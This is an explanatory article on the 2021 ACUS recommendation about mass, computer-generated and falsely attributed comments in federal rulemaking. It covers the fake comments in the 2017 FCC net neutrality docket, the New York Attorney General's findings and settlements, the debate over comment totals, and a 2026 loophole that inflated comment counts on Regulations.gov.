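# The Administrative Conference's 2021 Recommendation on Mass, Computer-Generated and Falsely Attributed Comments

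## Public comments on federal rules and the 2017 net neutrality docket

Recommendation 2021-1 advises United States federal agencies on three kinds of public comment. Mass comment campaigns are organized efforts that produce large numbers of identical or nearly identical comments. A computer-generated comment has content produced by software rather than by a person. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of someone who did not submit it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted the Recommendation in June 2021, a month after New York's Attorney General reported that most of the comments in the 2017 net neutrality docket were fake. ACUS is an independent federal agency whose members, up to 101 senior officials and outside experts, study other agencies' procedures and vote on improvements. Its recommendations are not binding. By statute, ACUS may study and recommend,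 and its Chair is responsible for "encouraging" agencies to follow the advice.

### How an agency takes comments

Federal agencies ordinarily make binding regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking, a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under Section 553 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and gives "interested persons" a chance to submit "written data, views, or arguments". After considering the submissions, it issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Some rules are exempt, including those on military and foreign affairs and those for which the agency finds good cause to skip the procedure.

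The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has almost nothing on what "considering" a comment involves, so courts have filled the gap. *Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, sets out the resulting duties. Agencies must respond to significant comments, meaning those that raise a relevant point and would require a change in the proposed rule if they were true or if the agency adopted them. A court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored such a comment. Agencies need not answer every comment individually, and they routinely write one reply to thousands of copies of the same letter. The APA does not require commenters to give their names or agencies to check the names they receive. The official tips for commenters say that "the comment process is not a vote", though people still dispute whether comment totals should matter.

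Online filing made it easier to submit comments in bulk. The E-Government Act of 2002 required agencies to accept comments electronically, where practical, and to put their dockets online. A docket is the public file that holds a proposed rule and the comments on it. Most agencies use a shared website, Regulations.gov. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet services, runs its own system, which accepts comments through a programming interface as well as a web form, so one program can file many comments without anyone filling in a form. For its 2017 net neutrality proceeding, the FCC also let organizations upload spreadsheets of comments through a file-sharing site.

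Once a campaign has a text and a list of names, each additional comment costs it almost nothing. Agencies could receive millions of comments on a proposal even before 2017. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted more than four million on a 2014 proposal about greenhouse gas emissions.

### What the FCC received in 2017

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, described the FCC's rules as barring providers from slowing or blocking websites and apps, or from charging companies more for faster speeds to consumers. The FCC adopted the rules in 2015 by placing broadband under Title II of the Communications Act, which covers telephone companies and other common carriers. In April 2017, under a new chairman, Ajit Pai, the FCC opened a docket on repealing them.

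The 2017 net neutrality docket received almost 22 million comments by the official close and about three million more afterwards, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article by the consultants who studied the problem for ACUS. Despite these numbers, the consultants saw no crisis for the regulatory state.

For an early Pew Research Center study, *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) downloaded 21.7 million comments and scored their texts for similarity from 0 to 1. They treated two comments as the same if the pair scored 0.95 or more. Two texts that differed only in sentence order and the capitalization of one word scored 0.98 and so matched, but a two-sentence comment did not match a copy cut down to its first sentence. On this test, 6% of the comments,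 about 1.3 million, were unique. Because the test catches only near-copies, the share that people composed independently was probably even lower.

Seven texts made up 38% of the docket. Six opposed the net neutrality rules, but the most common one supported them. It appeared 2.8 million times, and its wording matched a form on the website battleforthenet.com.

The timestamps are the most quoted part of the Pew study. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. The largest burst, of 475,482 comments, came on July 19 at 2:57:15 p.m. and consisted almost entirely of variations on the battleforthenet.com text. The three largest bursts supported net neutrality and the other six opposed it. Together, the nine account for about 1.2 million comments, between 5% and 6% of the total.

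Hitlin and his co-authors read the bursts as a likely sign of automation, which seems right, but automation is weak evidence of fraud here. The FCC had invited bulk uploads, and a spreadsheet of real supporters' comments could well produce the same pattern. The Pew authors also cautioned that there is nothing inherently wrong with bulk filing, and that a third party could have filed an organization's text without its involvement.

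About 57% of comments in the docket used either a disposable email address or one that appeared on at least one other comment. The most common name was "Net Neutrality", with nearly 17,000 filings, followed by "The Internet". The FCC's form was supposed to confirm email addresses, but only 3% of comments had definitely gone through that check.

In one of the nine bursts, on May 24, 86,237 comments against the rules arrived in one second. No two were exactly alike, but they were plainly the same letter. One accused Obama of reversing a free-market policy that had "functioned supremely well for decades"; another accused the previous administration of disrupting a free-market system that had "functioned fabulously smoothly for decades". The letters came from one of the more elaborate templates, a paragraph with slots and a short list of synonyms for each slot. Eleven slots with three choices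 each would give 177,147 different letters.

Researchers at the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, compared the 2017 docket with the FCC's 2014 docket on the same subject and found that form letters had risen from 76% of comments to 90%. In 2014 the letters were simple copies under different names. By 2017 some groups were rotating keywords and phrases, a method new to the FCC. Hahn, Lenard and colleagues (2020), in *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings*, compared it to "Mad Libs", the fill-in-the-blank word game. The rotation made form letters harder to spot, although heavy use of a fake email generator exposed many of them.

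The balance of opinion in the 2017 net neutrality docket depended on which comments an analyst excluded. In May 2017, when the docket held 1.1 million comments, the data scientist Jeffrey Fossett found that about 440,000 of them used a single text opposing net neutrality rules, apparently submitted under real people's names taken from hacked lists. Fortune (2017) reported that an estimated 97% of the remaining comments supported net neutrality.

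A later analysis by the data firm Emprata reached the opposite result after excluding 7.75 million comments with fictitious email domains and 1.72 million from unverifiable foreign addresses. Of the remaining comments, 69.9% favored repeal, according to Eggerton, in *BFA Study*. The executive summary of Emprata's *FCC Restoring Internet Freedom Docket* warns that genuine comments were difficult to identify because the FCC's system did not authenticate users. That warning deserved more attention than the percentage, because filtering out disposable addresses removes comments from invented people but leaves in those that use a real person's name and contact details. Emprata's client, Broadband for America, was a coalition of internet providers and trade groups. Its own campaign turned out to be the source of millions of comments that used real people's details in this way.

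The FCC voted for repeal on December 14, 2017. The final rule, published the following February, eliminated the bans on blocking, throttling and paid prioritization. Several senators had asked Pai to delay the vote. He replied in January letters (FCC, 2018) that the agency does not decide by tallying comments, had never verified commenters' identities, and had not relied on or cited comments that merely declared support or opposition under multiple names. Decker's *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal* quotes the order, which rejected calls for delay on the same ground. People who complained that someone had used their name could file a statement in the public record.

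### The New York Attorney General's count

Eric Schneiderman, then New York's Attorney General, began investigating whether commenters had used New Yorkers' identities without consent. Letitia James, a later Attorney General, published the findings in May 2021. Her office concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, as reported in Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments on the Year of Vote*. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* breaks down that number.

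| Source of the fake comments | Position | Number | Names on them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America | For repeal | 8.5 million | Real people, without their consent |
| One college student, aged 19 | For keeping the rules | 7.7 million | Made up |
| Unknown | For keeping the rules | 1.6 million | Made up |
| Total | | 17.8 million | |

The two lower rows add up to the 9.3 million comments that James's office attributed to false identities. Slightly more of the fakes therefore supported net neutrality than opposed it. The student worked alone with automated software. Emprata counted 7.75 million comments from fictitious email domains, which is so close to the student's total that the two sets are probably mostly the same comments.

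The law review article by ACUS's consultants uses the 9.3 million as the number of "malattributed" comments, their word for falsely attributed ones. That seems too low, because the industry campaign's 8.5 million comments bore the names of real people who had not submitted them, and such comments fit the definition better than comments under invented names do. They also did a kind of harm that comments under invented names do not. One was in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

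A duplicate comment is not necessarily fake. If about 4.2 million comments were not fake, and at most 1.3 million in the whole docket were unique, then roughly three million comments repeated someone else's text but did not count as fake. Presumably most came from people who found a form letter they agreed with and sent it in.

### How the lead generators produced comments

Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 49 cents for each fake comment. Its organizers wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, a phrase James's office quoted. A broadband executive who had once been FCC chairman emailed the coalition's executive committee that Pai should be able to talk about the large number of comments on his side. The campaign was an example of astroturfing, which means creating a false appearance of grassroots support, although such campaigns can in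 principle collect real signatures.

The campaign planned to collect the comments through lead generators, marketing firms that gather people's contact details and sell them. About 80% of the comments were to come from co-registration and the other 20% from online advertisements. In co-registration, a consumer enters a name and address on a website to claim a reward, such as a gift card, a discounted children's movie or a free trial of a male enhancement product. Next to the offer is a request to join the campaign against net neutrality rules. If the consumer agrees, the firm records the consent and passes on the details, and the campaign files a comment in that person's name.

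Nearly every firm failed to get consumers' consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces one chain of contracts. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which passed the work to a second company, which passed it to a small California advertising firm that BuzzFeed's reporters had earlier identified as LCX Digital. LCX claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to have comments filed for them, but none had agreed. LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and contact details from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online in 2016. It had reused most of the others, around 100,000, from a list it supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding. The names then went back up the chain as if each person had consented.

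None of these methods used generative AI. The student's operation used automated software and fake names, while the industry's used stock texts and copied lists. The most sophisticated technique in the docket was rotating synonyms. Soon after James published her findings, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was "relatively crude". They were already worried about how AI would change the next one.

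### Settlements and the question of liability

James's office reached agreements with six firms, three in 2021 for a total of $4.4 million and three in 2023 for $615,000. In the table, the 2021 payments come from Law & Crime and the other figures come from Insurance Journal.

| Firm | Year | Fake comments or responses in the FCC campaign | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent | 2021 | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
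| Opt-Intelligence | 2021 | More than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | 2021 | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 2023 | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 2023 | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | 2023 | More than 840,000 | $85,000 |

The column does not add up to 8.5 million because Ifficient passed on responses from lead generators it had hired, and because the 2023 figures count fabricated responses rather than filed comments. The payments had little relation to volume, with Fluent paying about 77 cents per fake comment and Lead ID two cents per fake response. LCX's sum includes $100,000 for the San Diego District Attorney's Office, and Ifficient's includes $21,250 for Colorado. The 2021 agreements also required the firms to reform how they run advocacy campaigns.

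The broadband companies paid no penalties. James's office found no evidence that they or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the lead generators' fraud, so it did not find that they had violated New York law. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* states that the companies had broken no laws, a slightly stronger claim than the office made. The office also concluded that the campaign's organizers had ignored significant red flags about whether the comments were authentic, and that their conduct raised "serious concerns". Several layers of contractors separated the campaign's funders from the fabricated names, which made direct knowledge hard to show.

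The same firms also fabricated responses for other clients. In four campaigns in 2017 and 2018, LCX fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Interior Department agency that oversees offshore drilling. Lead ID invented more than half a million responses for campaigns aimed at federal and state officials between 2017 and 2019. In all, James's office found more than a million fake comments in federal rulemakings other than the net neutrality docket.

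## What the consultants found and what ACUS advised

### From the 2018 forum to the vote

In 2011, well before the net neutrality repeal, ACUS recommended that agencies use software to find identical and nearly identical comments, acknowledge how many they received, and answer the shared text once. Reeve Bull, ACUS's research director, described that advice in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments*, an interview about plans to modernize online rulemaking.

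The work that led to Recommendation 2021-1 started with a 2018 forum on "mass and fake comments", according to *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by the ACUS attorney Danielle Schulkin. Agencies at the forum were not very worried. On the Regulatory Transparency Project's podcast *Deep Dive Episode 151*, recorded about two years after the forum, Bull recalled that most of them found computer-generated comments easy to recognize because the syntax was usually mangled. By then, he thought better algorithms were making that view out of date.

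In October 2019, the staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that agencies lacked processes and policies for identifying and managing such comments. Experts still disagreed about what counted as abuse when they met in January 2020 at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, according to Nextgov's *Fighting bots and comment spam* (2020). Sanith Wijesinghe of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, stressed the harm of putting a comment on the public record in someone's name without their consent, particularly for the next of kin if that person has died. Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, defended mass comment campaigns as a legitimate use of public comment and said that no submission to an agency had halted a rulemaking.

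Balla and Bull wrote the report for ACUS with five other consultants: Bridget Dooling, Emily Hammond, Michael Herz, Michael Livermore and Beth Noveck. In the summer and fall of 2020, the consultants interviewed staff at four agencies with large rulemaking dockets: the EPA, the FCC, the Department of Transportation and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They also interviewed the GSA officials responsible for the Federal Docket Management System, the software that agencies use behind Regulations.gov. A technical advisory group from government, industry and universities gave them feedback, as did agency officials at an online roundtable. The consultants note in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, the law review article based on the report, that they did not intend the interviews to be a representative or random sample.

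Agency staff can describe the burden of sorting comments better than anyone, but it is harder for them to judge whether comments influence them. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the net neutrality repeal, made this objection in ProMarket (2021). He wrote that agency experts no doubt believe that mass comments make no difference, just as doctors believe that gifts from drug companies do not affect their prescriptions.

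ACUS's Committee on Rulemaking met four times between April 16 and May 24, 2021, to discuss the draft. The project's web page, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (ACUS, 2021), lists sixteen written comments on the draft, including five from the law professor Richard Pierce and one from 84 advocacy organizations and individuals. The title's term for comments submitted under other people's names changed from "fraudulent" in early drafts to "malattributed" in the version that went to the full membership, and then to "falsely attributed" in the final text. ACUS adopted the Recommendation on June 17 (Free State Foundation, 2021), and it appeared in the Federal Register on July 8.

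### How the consultants assessed each kind of comment

In ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the consultants found that all these comments share some problems. Useful information is hard to extract from them, processing them takes staff time and money, and they can make the public doubt that a rule, or rulemaking in general, is legitimate. The relative importance of these problems varies a good deal with the kind of comment.

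Mass comments are mainly a problem of volume. The report uses the term when an agency receives far more comments than usual, such as thousands instead of a few dozen, but it concentrates on organized campaigns. Balla, who had studied more than 1,000 such campaigns, said on the Regulatory Transparency Project podcast that their comments tend to be short and to state little more than support or opposition. They are also less connected than substantive comments to the changes agencies make between a proposed and a final rule. Some campaigns, however, ask supporters such as small farmers or dry cleaners to describe how a rule would affect them, and Balla thought agencies would give those accounts more than cursory attention. Organizers told him they don't do this more often because participation plummets when members have to write something of their own.

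In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, Herz (2021) found a similar mixture in an Education Department docket. The department had published a request for information, which invites comments in much the same way as a proposed rule, and had received 48,332 comments by November 2021. Herz estimated that about 28,000 of them contained all or part of the same four-paragraph complaint, or a close variation. The docket also held personal experiences and useful suggestions, which staff had to find among the copies.

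Mass comments are the easiest kind for agencies to handle legally. In Bull's view, 50,000 copies of a comment give an agency no more to consider than one. The risk to legitimacy comes from people's expectations. Livermore said that agencies tell people their voice matters but then focus mostly on technical content, especially arguments that might come up in a lawsuit. He thought agencies should either make popular participation meaningful or say much more clearly that most such comments will have no influence.

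Bull said that if the name is the only inaccurate part of a falsely attributed comment, the agency should arguably still consider the information. But a name can affect how much weight a claim deserves. If someone falsely claims to be a doctor, that casts doubt on any medical facts in the comment. Schulkin gave another example, in which a business's opposition to a proposal looks like the views of individual community members. False attribution also harms the person whose name appears. The consultants saw legal issues under both criminal law and the APA, including whether a false name is a "material" falsehood.

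Computer-generated comments raise the question of whether a program can count as one of the APA's "interested persons". Bull thought one could argue that a person submitted the comment, because someone wrote the algorithm, or that only a computer did, in which case the agency may have no duty to consider it. He called this an open question, though he saw a strong argument for considering relevant information whatever its source.

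The "interested persons" question probably matters less in practice than it seems. Someone who reads a program's output, agrees with it and files it in their own name is surely an interested person. While the comment period is open, anyone could likewise adopt and file a useful bot comment that the agency had declined to consider. The difficult case is software that writes and files comments with nobody reviewing them. The consultants found that computer-generated comments can be hard to distinguish from others, so agencies may not know when they have received comments of this kind.

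Computer-generated comments could also be valuable. Participants in the ACUS process suggested that bots could gather scattered information or find typos, broken links and wrong legal citations in a proposed rule. In *Bot-Generated Comments on Government Proposals Could Be Useful Someday*, published five days after the vote, Dooling and Livermore (2021) agreed that the net neutrality bots had added nothing, but warned that overblown fears could prevent the development of tools that improve public participation.

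### Why they saw no crisis

In the 2022 article, the consultants explained why they did not see these comments as "a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". They wrote that nobody had found that the comments violated federal law, and that they knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm to particular rules or to rulemaking as a whole. They still recommended measures to reduce the costs.

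The conclusion fits what Balla said about ordinary rulemaking. Most proposed rules receive a few dozen comments, or a couple of hundred at most, mainly from companies and groups that deal with the agency regularly. Only a few prominent rules attract mass comments, and agencies rarely seem to change the content of those rules in response. If thousands of genuine copies have little effect on a rule's text, thousands of fake ones should have little effect too.

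However, Livermore himself pointed out a weakness in this kind of inference. Nobody can observe the same political system without mass comment campaigns, so it is hard to know whether agencies already write their proposals to avoid provoking one. The interviews also covered few agencies and could not measure whether fake comments had reduced public trust. The lack of a legal finding is weaker evidence than a finding that the comments were lawful. The evidence supports "no crisis" fairly well for agencies' workload and the content of rules, but much less well for legitimacy.

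### How the recommended measures work

ACUS staff, the consultants and the trade press describe the Recommendation as mostly practical advice on receiving, sorting and displaying comments. De-duplication software sorts comments by grouping texts that are, say, at least 95% identical, much as the Pew researchers did, so that staff can read each shared text once. A GSA spokesperson told Nextgov (*Spamming democracy*, 2023) that the docket system behind Regulations.gov includes such tools.

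In an invented example, an agency proposes to restrict a pesticide and receives 100,000 copies of a 600-word letter from a beekeepers' campaign. Most are exact copies or have a few changed words, but 300 include a 100-word paragraph the sender added about losing hives, and another 100 include a single added sentence of 20 words. At two minutes a letter, one person would need about 3,300 hours to read them all, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

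Suppose the software groups letters if at least 95% of the longer text also appears in the shorter one. The letters with an added paragraph score about 86%, so they fall outside the group and staff read them separately. That leaves 301 texts, or about ten hours of reading. But the letters with one added sentence score about 97% and stay in the group, where staff could easily miss the new sentence unless the software also marks differences. If a marketing firm had sent 5,000 of the letters under copied names, the software would group them with the rest without showing that anything was wrong.

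De-duplication therefore reduces the amount of reading and makes original information easier to find, but it doesn't establish who sent a comment. It also depends on senders using similar text, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* warned that more varied comments would strain the tools.

reCAPTCHA works earlier, when someone tries to file. It is a Google tool that tries to distinguish people from programs, most familiarly with an "I am not a robot" box. GSA had already added it to Regulations.gov in February 2021, four months before ACUS voted. According to GSA's *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2021), this meant that only "real people" could access the site, although they could still comment anonymously.

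This makes it harder for one program to file thousands of comments through the web form. It does not show who submitted a comment or whether that person wrote it, so a worker who pasted in comments under copied names would pass the test. Michael Fitzpatrick, Google's head of global regulatory affairs, acknowledged at the January 2020 meeting that the technology was aimed only at bots and that fraud by humans was the hardest kind to monitor.

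A test to confirm that users are human would also block legitimate bulk filing, so GSA opened a separate programming interface for organizations that submit their members' comments together. GSA used a commercial service to verify the identity of those organizations but, as far as GSA's description goes, did not check each name in the files they submitted. This check would probably have missed the consents that lead generators invented in the net neutrality campaign. By September 2025 GSA had disabled the interface, and a coalition was asking for its return, according to the American Governance Institute's *GSA Urged to Restore Public Comment Submission API* (2025).

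ACUS also suggested that agencies welcome identical comments as one filing with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. As with a petition, the agency receives one text and a list of names, which saves processing and keeps the docket short. The 84 organizations and individuals who wrote to ACUS about its draft filed in much the same way. The signatures could still be false, and campaigns may not want to cooperate because they may well prefer to announce 100,000 comments. Balla found that campaigns often aim to impress Congress and the press, or to show members that the organization is active.

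When copies do arrive separately, agencies can post one representative example online, or only the parts of each comment that differ from the common text. In the invented pesticide docket, the second option would show the 100 added sentences. ACUS advised agencies that do either to include the copies in any total they report. A shorter display makes a docket easier to search, but the agency still has to receive and process every comment. A shorter display may also make abuse harder to discover, because people can't find their own names on comments that the docket doesn't show, and Pew could not have detected bursts of filings from a single posted example. Agencies could reduce this problem by keeping the full set available for download.

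Next TV reported that ACUS advised agencies to let people whose names were falsely attached to comments have those comments anonymized or removed from the online docket, and to record there what they did. An agency that relies on a falsely attributed comment should note that too. The FCC had instead invited people to add their own statements to the record. Removal is better for anyone who does not want to be associated with the comment, but it comes after the harm, depends on someone noticing, and cannot be requested by people who have died.

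Agencies could instead verify commenters' identities before accepting comments, but neither Schulkin nor Next TV lists this among ACUS's measures. Dooling told Nextgov that "a number of people will just not comment" under such a rule. She questioned whether a false attribution does enough harm to justify making it harder for everyone to comment. That depends partly on how many people the check would deter, and she gave no estimate.

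Finally, ACUS encouraged agencies to say more clearly which comments would help them most. An agency might, for example, ask beekeepers for the dates and locations of their losses. Pierce similarly argued in The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments in Administrative Rulemaking* (2021), a series of essays by participants in the project, that educating the public would discourage mass comments. Clearer guidance could improve the information agencies receive and correct the belief that they count comments as votes. It will probably do less to change campaigns whose main audience is Congress or their own members, and people who file under false names have no reason to follow it.

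The consultants also suggested ways to gather opinions outside the comment period. Balla and Bull both favored using advance notices more often, in which an agency asks for views before it has settled on a proposal. Bull also suggested listening sessions and, in rare cases, a demographically representative "citizen jury". Such a group could show what a cross-section of the public thinks, which comments cannot do because people with strong views are the most likely to submit them.

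### Why ACUS did not rule on the value of these comments

Schulkin wrote that everyone involved in the project agreed it was wrong to steal identities and attach them to comments. They disagreed about the value of mass or computer-generated comments. Some participants wanted agencies to discourage mass campaigns, arguing that rulemaking is not a public vote and that the letters only add work. Others thought agencies could learn from mass comments about public values or how well people would comply with a rule.

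ACUS left the disagreement over the comments' value unresolved because high-profile rules would continue to attract them and agencies would have to deal with them either way. It instead offered advice on managing comments of any volume and origin. This was a sensible way to get useful advice adopted, though the measures are not entirely neutral. Reading a shared text once fits the view that comments matter for the information they contain, while including every copy in the reported total leaves some room for the view that numbers matter too.

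Randolph May, a senior fellow of ACUS and president of the Free State Foundation, a think tank, generally supported the Recommendation but wanted ACUS to go further. In a separate statement, he hoped ACUS would next consider whether agencies should curb mass computer-generated filings like those that had overwhelmed the net neutrality docket.

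## The dispute over comment totals and false names

May's statement was one of three that ACUS published with the Recommendation. Such statements are fairly rare and usually record disagreement with the vote, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Randolph J. May on Mass Comments and the FCC’s Net Neutrality Proceedings*. May and the other two contributors, the law professors Richard Pierce and Nina Mendelson, broadly supported the Recommendation but disagreed about the value of mass comments, the question it had left open.

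### Whether preferences belong in the record

May and Pierce argue that rulemaking is not a plebiscite, or direct public vote. In *Mass Comments Should Be Discouraged* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Pierce argues that to defend a rule, an agency needs evidence and answers to any well-supported objections. A letter that only states support or opposition helps with neither. Pierce concludes that mass comments have "no value" to the decision, and that their number mostly reflects how good organizations are at persuading "naïve" people to send them.

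He also expects the problem to grow. If people believe that totals decide rules, each side has a reason to outspend the other, and companies in other industries will copy what the broadband companies did. May thought this had already happened, and that the campaigns on both sides must have assumed the larger total would help them win. He had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, and he wrote that the flood of comments in 2017 often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for comments with useful information.

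The spending shows that a large total was worth money to somebody, but not that the FCC counted comments, because a campaign can also use a total to impress Congress or the press. May also called all 22 million comments "mass, computer-generated form comments", though they included letters that real people chose to send.

Mendelson's reply starts with the word "views" in the APA's list of what interested persons may submit. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *Nina A. Mendelson on the Value of Comments from Individual Members*, she argues that the relevance of a preference depends on what the agency must decide under the statute. Public affection for an animal has no direct bearing on whether it is endangered. But technical data cannot settle how the Bureau of Land Management should carry out its duty to balance recreation and scenery against logging and mining, or questions about the dignity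 of wheelchair users in a rule on accessible bathrooms.

She also objects to dismissing comments because an advocacy group supplied the words. Companies pay lawyers to write their comments, and agencies still treat the views as the company's own. This is a good answer to the complaint that form letters are not authentic, but a weaker one to the complaint that they are repetitive, since a lawyer's comment would get no extra weight if it were submitted 50,000 times. The APA's wording doesn't resolve the complaint about repetition either. It lets people submit their views, but *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that it does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

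The 84 organizations and individuals who wrote to ACUS worried more about how agencies would treat genuine campaigns. In their letter, which the ACLU's *Coalition Letter to the Administrative Conference of the United States* (2021) dates to May 11, they objected to treating real mass comments as an undue burden and to displaying them in ways that could hide how many people had commented. Free Press, one of the signers, welcomed a newer draft that tried to separate real comments from fake ones, but still feared the proposal would denigrate mass comments as disruptive.

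There is little disagreement that rulemaking is not a plebiscite. Mendelson calls the issue a "red herring" in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, because nobody argues that rulemaking could be one. According to the Free State Foundation (2017), May agreed with her in 2017 that a large volume of comments should serve as a "trigger", by which he meant that the agency should take extra care over the facts and the law. Mendelson wants the agency to investigate commenters' views too, and at least to answer them briefly.

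### What a total can tell an agency

A comment total is a poor measure of public opinion. Bull pointed out on the Regulatory Transparency Project podcast that an organization might produce 60,000 comments by mobilizing its members, but that total would not show what a representative sample of the public would think.

Totals also don't measure strength of feeling well. Suppose one group emails two million supporters and 2% of them comment, while another asks 50,000 supporters and 30% comment. The agency receives 40,000 comments from the first group and 15,000 from the second, although the second group's supporters were fifteen times as likely to respond. The agency can't compare these response rates unless it knows how many people each group asked.

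Livermore answered that voters also select themselves, and that choosing to take part shows a commitment worth hearing. That seems a fair reason to listen to commenters but a weak reason to compare comment totals, because an election, unlike a comment period, has a list of eligible voters and allows each of them one ballot.

Totals are more useful as a warning. Bull was skeptical of them as a measure of opinion, but thought an agency could learn from a huge response how people would react to a rule. Mendelson calls this a "yellow flag". Balla gave the best example on the podcast, though he acknowledged that he was still relying on a single anecdote more than twenty years old. Around the end of the Clinton administration, the Department of Agriculture proposed standards for organic labels, and so many farmers and consumers objected that the department rethought its approach.

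Other examples involve warnings that agencies missed. The Coast Guard planned live-fire training zones on the Great Lakes in the early 2000s and later abandoned them. Mendelson argues that the agency would have discovered the public's resistance if it had seriously sought comments. Livermore mentioned the seatbelt warning systems that regulators required decades ago, which so many people hated that Congress intervened. He suspected that the prospect of mass comments would have made the regulators more cautious. Both claims are plausible but cannot be checked.

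Mendelson describes how the Department of Transportation used such a warning about airbags. Many people wrote to the department asking to be allowed to turn off their airbags, partly because of largely unfounded fears about the danger. The department learned from the letters that there was a problem, but it needed focus groups to work out how to respond. After convening them, it chose a public information campaign instead of allowing widespread deactivation.

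An agency also needs to know something about who wrote the comments before it can use their number to predict compliance. Ten thousand objections from people who would have to obey a rule are decent evidence that some of them will resist it. If the rule doesn't affect the people objecting, their comments are evidence of political trouble at most.

Mendelson and Free Press add that mass comments give a voice to people whom industry lobbyists otherwise drown out. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord concludes in *Chapter 5 Conclusion* that public interest groups sponsor the overwhelming majority of pressure campaigns, so discouraging campaigns would hurt those groups more than businesses. But Balla and his colleagues found no campaigns that came from tribal governments or represented Native American interests. Campaigns seem to do more to offset industry's advantage than to reach the people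 with the least representation.

### The comment counts of 2026

All of this assumes the totals are roughly right, but in 2026 some were badly wrong. That May, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed rules for federal grants that would give political appointees power over which research gets funded. McKenzie (2026), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics, reported 496,769 comments by the July 13 deadline. Environmental Protection Network's *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026) used the same total to show public opposition.

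Christopher Marcum and Abigail Haddad, who were analyzing the comments, suspected the number was inflated. When someone attached a file on Regulations.gov, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person and, if so, how many. The site added the number entered, up to 999,999, to the docket's total. For *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), they tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket that had 310 comments. They filed one comment and claimed it represented 999,999 entities. By the next day, the total was over a million.

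Marcum and Haddad guessed in July that the true OMB count was close to the 50,000 or so comments then on the site. That was much too low. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026), they reported that OMB had posted 164,654 comments by October, which is still a very large number but about a third of the advertised total. The inflated total did not affect the finding that 94% of the comments published by July 9 opposed the proposal, because that finding came from analyzing the comments themselves.

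Marcum and Haddad then compared the received and posted counts for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most of the counts matched closely. The strangest exception was a maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model, with 656,575 comments received and four posted. The analysts could not prove that anyone had inflated the received count, but they could not think of another explanation.

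A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have a legitimate explanation. The EPA posts one representative letter for each mass campaign, so its 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects shows 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. Counting the copies, as ACUS had advised, is honest, but outsiders can't check the total against the comments on the site.

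GSA removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, and relabeled the count six days later, but left the old totals unchanged. The fix was necessary, but a petition with 50,000 real signatures, which the question had let count as 50,000 people, now presumably counts as one submission. Some of the missing OMB comments may have been signatures of this kind. The change gives campaigns a reason to fill the docket with separate letters instead of filing jointly as ACUS had suggested. A reader of the July article made much the same objection, having audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments and found no inflated numbers from legitimate organizations.

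Marcum and Paine found that agencies published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on Regulations.gov in 2008–2015 and 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A small number of dockets with huge responses account for the growth, and such dockets are becoming more common, though agencies did not open more dockets overall. The pattern fits Pierce's prediction of escalation, but a run of unusually controversial proposals could also explain it. The figures cover only published comments, so they leave out most copies of form letters sent to the EPA. They also exclude comments filed in the FCC's separate system.

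### How serious a false name is

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 1001) makes it a felony to knowingly make a "materially false" statement in a matter before the federal government. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Seeks Wider Investigation of Fake Comments* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner, cited the law against the fake net neutrality comments. Feld reported in ProMarket that the consultants doubted whether it applied. By his account, they argued that a false name on a mass comment is not material to the proceeding because mass comments have no real effect on the outcome.

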